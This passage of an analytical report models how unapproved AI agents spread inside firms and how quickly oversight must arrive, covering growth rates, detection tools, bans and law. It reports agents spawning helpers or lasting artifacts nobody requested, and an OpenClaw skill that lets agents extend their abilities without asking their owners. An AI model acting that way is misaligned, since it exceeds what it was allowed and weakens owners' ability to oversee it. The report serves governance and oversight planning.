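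This is the closest thing to a measurement of agents building equipment for other agents, but it is mostly evidence about ρ, because somebody generally wanted the server and asked an agent to help write it. A server also isn't an agent, since it does nothing until an agent calls it, just as a scheduled script does nothing until its set time.

The number of public tools in Stein's data rose from about 4,900 to 177,000 in 13 months, doubling every two and a half months. That is close to the pace of Gartner's forecast. But the standard was only two months old at the start, and the total is cumulative, so it includes any tools that people have stopped using. It doesn't measure retirement, which is half of the model.

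Agents could even make such counts fall. Stein points out that an agent that can build a reliable tool on the spot has less need for a public one. The tool might exist for only ten minutes, or stay on a laptop, where it wouldn't appear in any public count.

### Nobody has measured how often agents reproduce

Canale and Soulis support the idea of reproduction partly with another of Stein's results, the rise of "action" tools. These tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rather than only reading or analysing. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

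An agent needs tools of this kind to create anything lasting, so the rise makes reproduction more feasible, but it doesn't show that reproduction happens. Most action tools in the study support tasks such as editing files, and an agent that edits 1,000 files may create no new artifacts. The percentages are also based on installations, not use. They cover only the fifth of servers with download data, and each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the data show agents acting more, "not that their artifacts reproduce".

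There is more evidence on temporary helper agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents jobs such as summarising the security of a billing system from 100 files, with prompts that neither asked for helpers nor ruled them out. Claude Sonnet 5 started helpers in 61 of 100 runs, Claude Fable in 44 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 74. Claude Opus 5 and the agents running in Google's Gemini CLI or OpenAI's Codex never did.

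Permission to start helpers affects some models but not others. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Codex started between four and 20 helpers per run when the prompt said it could, while Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never started any on two tasks, even with permission. If the same is true of lasting artifacts, σ depends partly on the model. A firm's σ could then jump on the day a vendor updates its software, without any change in what employees do, which has no precedent in the history of spreadsheets or cloud services.

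But σ covers only artifacts that last, and none of these tests measured those. For example, a helper that reads 20 files and then ends adds nothing to X(t). Putting the figures from these tests into the equation would therefore be very misleading.

OpenClaw comes closer to lasting change. Its agents use "skills", sets of instructions and scripts that people share through a public registry called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill there was one that lets an agent find and add more skills by itself. An agent with that skill can permanently extend its abilities without asking its owner. Adding skills doesn't create another agent, so the number of agents stays the same, but each one becomes harder to oversee.

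The registry grew quickly and then slowed. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the number of listed skills nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 to 65,175. Three weeks later, in mid-July, it was 68,096, a growth rate that would take about 11 months to double the total. New listings had peaked in March and fallen to a fraction of that level by May.

If existing skills had been leading to the creation of more skills, the percentage growth rate should have stayed high for longer. Instead, growth followed public interest in OpenClaw, as did the number of exposed control panels. This is only moderate evidence against compounding, because skills aren't agents and the study doesn't show how many of the skills were written by agents. It does show that easy creation alone doesn't sustain rapid growth.

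### Limits that the model leaves out

Growth can't slow down in a linear model, so it is bound to be exponential once the stock passes the threshold. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, and mention employees' attention, computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks as limits that a real organisation would hit.

Computing power is the most concrete of these. When Anthropic's staff put a team of 100 agents on one shared machine, Martin reports, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The staff reached 1,000 agents by giving each one its own small virtual machine, which an agent on an accountant's laptop can't easily arrange. Vendors also build in limits. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), helpers in Anthropic's coding agent can by default start further helpers only to a depth of three layers, and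 no more than 20 can run at once. The cap on numbers is much the tighter limit, because three layers would allow 8,420 helpers if each agent could start 20. A setting called ultracode lifts that cap.

Cost limits growth in the number of agents less than it used to. The 1,000 agents used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that models produce and vendors charge for) as Anthropic's earlier proof of the same theorem, although they built on some of the earlier results. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that better coordination let teams of agents build a database program of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Lin works for Cursor, which sells coding agents. If the cost of running an agent halved every 14 months, a fixed budget could pay for 5% more agents each month indefinitely.

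Human attention limits agents whose work somebody has to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But a forgotten scheduled job needs nobody's attention, so this limit applies least to the artifacts that matter most for σ.

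Expiring credentials could do more, because they retire artifacts that everyone has forgotten. Suppose every artifact needs a login that lasts a year, and owners renew only half of them. That would remove about 5.6% of artifacts a month. Added to the 5% already disappearing in the example without a ceiling, it would bring δ to just over 10%, slightly above the σφ of 10%. The stock would then have a ceiling again, but a high one, at about 150 artifacts per employee. Expiry also wouldn't stop an agent that runs under its owner's everyday login or has enough access to renew its own.

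Useful work must run out eventually. This limit can be modeled by replacing σφ with σφ(1 − x/K), where x is the number of artifacts per employee and K is the number at which agents would find nothing left worth building. With K = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the stock levels off at about 59 artifacts per employee, years too late to help a security team. K isn't fixed either, since new artifacts create more work. Wilmers and colleagues found employees building tools just to monitor what their agents were doing.

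Abandonment limits the spread of agents less than it limits cloud services, because a forgotten scheduled agent can keep creating artifacts, while a service that nobody opens does nothing. The δ in the equation covers both removal and abandonment. Only removal reliably stops agents from reproducing, so their effective δ may be well below what the older records suggest.

### What it would take to measure σ

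A firm could estimate σ from a fairly simple log of when each lasting artifact appeared, when it stopped working, whether it is an agent, and whether a person asked for it. The firm would divide the number of artifacts that nobody asked for by the number of months that agentic artifacts had been running. It could estimate φ and δ from the same log.

The hard part is deciding when a person has asked for an artifact. If an employee tells an agent to build a Monday report, the resulting job belongs in ρ. If a year later that job creates a Tuesday job without being asked, the new job belongs in σ, even though it serves a purpose that a person once chose. A workable rule would be to count an artifact towards σ unless a person requested or approved that particular one.

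The log wouldn't have to cover a long period. If a fifth of artifacts are agents and 5% of artifacts disappear each month, the stock grows without limit once σ exceeds 0.25, or one new artifact per agent every four months. At that rate, a firm that followed 200 agentic artifacts for three months would expect about 150 unrequested new ones. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that σ was below 0.005, provided it could spot new artifacts when they appeared. A firm that found only a third of them would estimate σ at a third of its true value.

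An average from typical agents could still miss a few prolific ones. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, one set of tasks made up 15% of the hard tasks but accounted for 63% of the helpers created on all the hard tasks. If lasting artifacts are as unevenly spread, a sample of 200 might contain none of the agents responsible for most of the growth. Microsoft, which has more than 50 million agents in its registry, could find them much more easily. It would need to publish how many of each month's new agents were created by another agent, and how many of those are still running a year later.

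## When would oversight have to arrive?

A firm that can cope with at most twice its current number of unapproved agents needs working oversight before that number doubles. That gives it 11 to 22 months if agents spread like the older technologies, and less than three months if Gartner's forecast for large companies is right. A programme that takes 18 months to set up would be ready in time only at the slow end of the first range. Most firms should therefore start listing their agents now, and put automatic limits on new ones while they work out detailed rules.

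### How long cloud oversight took

The first averages that Skyhigh and Netskope published, for the second half of 2013, show that their typical customer already used hundreds of cloud services. Both companies sold cloud access security brokers, which *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes as tools that sit between employees and cloud services. A broker watches the traffic and can block an unapproved service or stop a confidential file from leaving the company. Larger companies such as Cisco and McAfee had joined the market by 2018.

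Written rules took a few years to become common. CIO Dive's *One-third of shadow IT services present significant risk to the enterprise* reports a Skyhigh finding that 61% of large enterprises had a cloud governance policy. The article is undated but probably appeared before McAfee bought Skyhigh in 2018, which would put the finding at most about four years after the first counts. The enterprises were probably Skyhigh's own customers, so the share among all large firms may well have been lower.

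Employees did not always follow a policy when their organisation had one. In these organisations, the IT department endorsed only 5.4% of the cloud services in use, permitted another 63.4% with security controls, and did not allow the remaining third.

The delay also meant that policies had more services to cover. Skyhigh's average rose from 545 services per firm in autumn 2013 to 1,427 in late 2016, so an average firm that spent those three years writing its policy had to apply it to 2.6 times as many. The average kept rising in 2017 and 2018, when many firms already had policies.

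### Where oversight of AI stands

In Microsoft's surveys of data security professionals, 47% of organisations had specific controls on generative AI in 2025, up eight points in a year. At that pace, the share would reach 61% in spring 2027, about four and a half years after ChatGPT came out. That would be roughly as slow as the spread of cloud governance. But two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and a firm can have either controls or a policy without the other.

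Most of these controls seem to be for chatbots. Respondents' top priorities were to stop employees uploading sensitive data (42%), train them in secure use (38%), and detect risky users and sensitive data in AI tools (37% each). A firm could do all of this well and still not know how many agents it has or who owns them. 38% of respondents were worried about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight.

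Other surveys show even less oversight. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, in which only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. Gartner reported in April 2026 that just 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for AI agents, but its announcement doesn't include the sample size or the wording of the question. The 13% also measures satisfaction, so a careful firm with decent controls might still say they weren't right.

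Oversight of chatbots came late at several of the Australian infrastructure operators interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues. Employees were already in the habit of using public chatbots before the organisation introduced a policy or an approved tool. One manager said the "inertia" of that early use had continued. But the operators may still have time to set up oversight of agents before unapproved ones spread, since none had noticed any.

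### What a delay costs

If a programme takes *L* months to set up and the stock of agents doubles every *d* months, the stock grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

before the programme starts work. The table shows this factor for the two rates based on cloud services, the recent growth of Microsoft's agent registry and Gartner's forecast.

| Time to set up | *d* = 22 months (cloud, slow case) | *d* = 11 months (cloud, fast case) | *d* = 7.9 months (Microsoft's registry) | *d* = 2.7 months (Gartner) |
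|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 18 months | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 36 months | 3.1 | 9.7 | 24 | 10,000 |

Eighteen months is a realistic set-up time for a large organisation. IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI* mentions that JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and announced its own interface for AI models in August 2024, 8 to 20 months later. Some organisations are much slower. One of the Australian interviewees described working in five-year planning cycles. In five years, the stock would grow 6.6-fold at the slowest rate and 44-fold if it doubled every 11 months.

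A firm can also work backwards from the number of agents it could oversee. Suppose it has 40 unapproved agents and enough staff to oversee 200. The number of agents will reach 200 after log₂(200/40) = 2.3 doublings. That takes 51 months at the slowest rate, 26 months if the number doubles every 11 months, 18 months at the registry's rate and six months at Gartner's. If the oversight programme takes 18 months to set up, the firm has to start within 33 months at the slowest rate, or within about eight months at the 11-month rate. At the registry's rate it has to start immediately, and at Gartner's it would have had to start a year ago.

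If the firm has undercounted its agents, the deadline is much earlier. Finding only a third of them would leave it with 1.6 doubling times less warning than its count implies. It would really have 120 agents, and the total would reach 200 in 16 months even at the slowest rate, so an 18-month programme would be late in all four cases.

### Inventory, rules or limits at creation

Experts disagree on what to do first. Gartner's six steps start with setting rules on who can build and share agents and what the agents can connect to. The next steps are to take an inventory of agents and then to manage each one's identity, permissions and retirement. Canale and Soulis put detection first, because a firm can't deliberately retire an agent it hasn't found.

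The right order depends partly on the growth rate. In the example above, the firm with 40 known agents will have about 70 when its 18-month programme begins if the stock doubles every 22 months, and about 124 if it doubles every 11. Suppose its team can then review ten agents a month. At the slower rate, the team will have reviewed every agent, including those staff add in the meantime, in just under ten months. At the faster rate it never catches up, because the stock is growing by eight agents a month when the reviews begin and by more than ten a month after four months.

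If the stock of agents doubles about every two years, it is therefore sensible for a firm to take an inventory before setting rules, because it has time to find out what employees are building before it decides what to forbid. If the stock doubles every 11 months, the firm needs either more reviewers each year or rules that exempt simple agents from a full review. At Gartner's rate, no team could keep up, and only controls that apply automatically when someone creates an agent would work. The platform could require a named owner, give the agent read-only access by default and switch it off after six months unless the owner renews it.

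Limits of this kind take almost no staff time per agent, and a firm can set them before it has a complete list of its agents. Some of the Australian organisations had already gone further by disabling agent features in software they otherwise allowed. But a platform's settings have no effect on a script running on someone's laptop. Strict settings might encourage people to write such scripts, so a firm that relies on limits at creation still needs a way to find agents running outside the platform.

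Limits imposed when agents are created can also slow growth permanently, whereas a one-off clean-up only delays it. In Canale and Soulis's model, restricting what agents can access lowers the rate at which people and agents create new tools. This matters most if agents ever start reproducing faster than firms retire them.

### What became of 27 shadow systems

Organisations don't always remove an unapproved tool when they find it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems, mostly in medium-sized and large German and Swiss organisations. After the systems came to light, the organisations replaced 11 and shut down four without a replacement. They kept the other 12, leaving eight with the business units that had created them and moving four to the IT department.

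If agents followed the same pattern, about 15 of every 100 discovered would disappear without a replacement, 41 would be replaced, and 44 would keep running, ideally with an owner and proper controls. A forecast that counts every discovered agent as retired would therefore overestimate the retirement rate. Replacing an agent also takes work, though probably less than replacing a database.

The study also has some of the best evidence for acting early. Organisations discontinued only two of the eight systems with many users, compared with 13 of the 19 with fewer users. The widely used systems were harder to remove because people had built their work around them. But they may also have survived because they were better, since organisations mostly discontinued systems that had both technical faults and problems with the people or suppliers behind them. The 27 systems are not a representative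 sample, because interviewees were asked for revealing cases.

Some replacements went more smoothly because the IT department worked with the person who had built the original. At one IT services firm, the employee who had built a home-made planning database helped create its successor. The same approach makes sense for agents, because an agent's instructions may be the only written record of how someone does a job.

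### Do bans and approved tools slow the spread?

Canale and Soulis cite Bello and Hastings's model for the claim that banning personal AI accounts leaves risk close to where it was. The model can't support much weight on this point, because the result is largely an assumption. It scores the share of standard AI safeguards that a firm can't enforce when employees use their own accounts:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *c*)

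The model includes seven types of technical control, such as web filters and tools that stop data leaving, and *c* is the share of them that the firm has in place. In the model, a ban is a written policy with no technical controls, so *c* is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. Adding a web filter would raise *c* to 1/7 and reduce the gap to 0.67, while having all seven controls would reduce it to 0.08. Bello and Hastings chose these parameters themselves, partly from published research, and describe the model as directional rather than empirical.

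Evidence from real bans is limited and mixed. Only one of the 27 Australian operators reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. That is some evidence for acting before habits form, but it comes from one organisation's self-report, and its managers may not know what employees do on their phones. Interviewees elsewhere doubted that blocking could eliminate shadow AI, and some feared it would push use onto personal devices.

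Approved alternatives have a better reputation, but the evidence for them is not much stronger. The claim that they cut unauthorised use by 89% has no clear origin. A similar figure comes from *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%*, a case study by Aona, which sells AI controls. Prompts that staff at an unnamed organisation sent to tools other than the approved one, Microsoft Copilot, fell by 92.8% in 30 days.

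The organisation blocked unapproved tools while steering staff to Copilot, so the case doesn't show what an approved tool achieves by itself. Aona's product includes a browser extension, which presumably can't see prompts typed on a private phone. If 300 of every 1,000 prompts had moved to phones, the real fall would have been about 63%. The figure also covers only chatbot prompts at one customer that the vendor chose to publicise. It shows that visible use can fall sharply within a month, but not what a typical firm should expect, especially for agents.

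People's reasons for using unapproved tools suggest a smaller effect. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a health information company, asked healthcare staff why they had used unapproved AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 42% wanted to work faster, 29% were curious or experimenting, and 23% said the unapproved tools worked better than the approved ones. A good approved tool might satisfy those who want speed or a better tool, but probably not those who just want to try something new. At the Australian operators, approved tools reduced the risk but didn't fully replace public tools.

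Even a very successful substitution is a one-off cut, so it only delays the spread of unsanctioned agents unless it also slows later growth. A 92.8% cut, if a firm could achieve it for agents, would delay the spread by almost seven years at the slowest growth rate but only ten months at Gartner's.

### The case for waiting

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which effects will need controlling. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Unapproved agents fit this description quite well, because firms don't yet know which kinds will cause serious harm, and the 27 shadow systems suggest that widely used agents will be hard to remove.

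The main argument for waiting is that early rules are likely to be crude. Gartner warned in May 2026 that applying the same rules to every agent would slow down simple, useful ones and drive employees to build agents in secret, or else leave the most independent ones with too few controls. It proposes four levels of autonomy, with stricter controls at each:

| Level | What the agent does | Main controls |
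|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads data and answers the person who asked | Limited data access, usage logs |
| Advise | Drafts or recommends, and a person acts | Accuracy tests, training on when to trust it |
| Act with approval | Acts after a person approves each action | Security tests, a record of approvals |
| Act autonomously | Acts by itself within set limits | Constant monitoring, automatic shut-off, quick reversal |

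A firm with 50 agents, of which 40 only read and summarise, would need 250 hours to give each one a standard five-hour review. If it instead spent half an hour on each simple agent and ten hours on each of the others, the reviews would take 120 hours, and the riskier agents would get twice as much scrutiny. However, agents can move between risk levels. If the owner of a read-only agent gives it permission to send email, its original review is out of date.

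Gartner's argument against uniform rules is persuasive, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. During a year's wait, the number of agents would grow by 46% at the slowest rate and by 113% if it doubled every 11 months. Many firms could accept 46% growth in return for better rules. At Gartner's rate, the number would grow 22-fold, and rules designed for the original agents might be useless by then.

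Nobody knows which rate applies to a given firm, so measuring it is more useful than most other early steps. Two counts three months apart would easily distinguish Gartner's rate, at which the number of agents would more than double in that time, from the slower ones. A firm with only 40 agents would need longer to tell a doubling time of 11 months from one of 22, because the difference after three months is about four agents.

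Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Expiry dates and read-only defaults fit this advice because an administrator can relax them in minutes if they turn out to be too strict. A total ban is harder to reverse because employees who have learned to hide their agents may not come forward when it ends.

### How well can firms find agents on laptops?

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows laptops for agents. It looks for programs that connect to an AI model and run commands on the machine, and checks the laptop's installed software and settings. They tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, such as installing a software package, and repeated the whole test five times.

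With ordinary user rights, Agent Detector caught each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it caught two of them in only three runs out of five. It raised no false alarms. Two simpler rules that considered only how programs behaved missed two or three agents and wrongly flagged four of the nine workloads. Three of those four were nearly identical to the agents but connected to ordinary online services instead of AI models. A firm that relied on behaviour alone would therefore bother many employees who weren't using AI.

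The test is too small to predict results across a company. With 12 agents, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and with nine workloads, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 34%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. They scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when it was easiest to spot, but the program normally scans once an hour.

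Repeated scans help catch agents that run intermittently, which a single scan usually misses. In the test, 15 of 40 scans caught the one agent of this kind. If it behaved the same way all day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have a 98% chance of catching it at least once. They would probably still miss a script that runs for a few seconds each morning. The program is good enough to start an inventory, but its count should be treated as a minimum.

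When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it asks the employee to acknowledge a notice but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people use these tools in good faith, and that blocking too early pushes them towards tools the firm can't see. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test whether the notice changes what people do. An agent that can make payments or delete records may need to be stopped before its owner reads the notice.

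### What the law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act won't make most firms act any sooner. Many of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment passed in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If unapproved agents spread as earlier shadow IT did, their number will be 1.5 to 2.1 times today's by December 2027 and 1.9 to 3.5 times today's by August 2028.

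Most unapproved agents will probably fall outside these duties. An agent that chases unpaid invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that a recruiter builds to rank job applicants probably would. The recruiter's employer can't make that agent comply without knowing it exists.

One duty already applies to a much wider range of AI. From February 2025, the Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Canale and Soulis explain that the Digital Omnibus weakened this to a duty to support the development of that literacy. They think a notice about its AI policy would help a firm meet this duty. But they leave open whether an employer is legally responsible, as the "deployer", for a tool that an employee uses without permission.

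Other laws can delay oversight. French employers must tell employees about monitoring software before using it to collect information about them, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Canale and Soulis advise firms to assume that EU data protection law also requires a formal impact assessment. If these steps take three months, the stock of unsanctioned agents would grow by 10% to 21% in that time at the rates seen in the precedents. Firms should therefore start these steps while they are still choosing a detection tool.

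Official instructions can work quickly when they concern a specific product. All the Australian operators blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the government advised them to, although they disagreed about almost every other tool. Governments can't do the same for agents that employees write themselves, because there is no product to name.

### Signs that a firm should move faster

Many firms tighten their rules only after an incident. Bello and Hastings describe a community bank where, in 2026, an employee uploaded customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and restricted access to its data. A few regular measurements could give a firm earlier warning. The thresholds below are judgements based on the growth rates above, and a bank should probably set stricter ones than a design studio.

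| What to measure | How | Move faster if |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the stock | Two counts three months apart, using the same method | It grows by more than 21%, which means doubling in under 11 months |
| Review backlog | New agents and completed reviews each month | New agents outnumber reviews three months in a row |
| Hidden agents | Overlap between two ways of finding agents | The estimated total is more than 1.5 times the known number |
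| Agents without owners | Agents whose owner has left or is unknown | Their share rises two quarters in a row |
| Risky access | Agents that can act without approval | Any of them can make payments or change customer records |
| Unrequested agents | A log of who or what created each agent | Any lasting agent exists that no person asked for |

The measure of hidden agents is based on a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a laptop scan finds 60 agents and a staff survey finds 40, with 20 appearing in both. The survey found a third of the agents in the scan. If it also found a third of all agents, the total is about 120. The firm has found 80 of them, which puts it at the threshold. The real total could be higher, because employees may forget to mention the same agents that the scan misses.

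Small firms should check who built the new agents before reacting to the growth figure. In a firm with 40 agents, growth of 21% is only about eight agents, which a single developer could create in an afternoon. If eight different people had each built their first agent, the same increase would be much better evidence that agent use was spreading.
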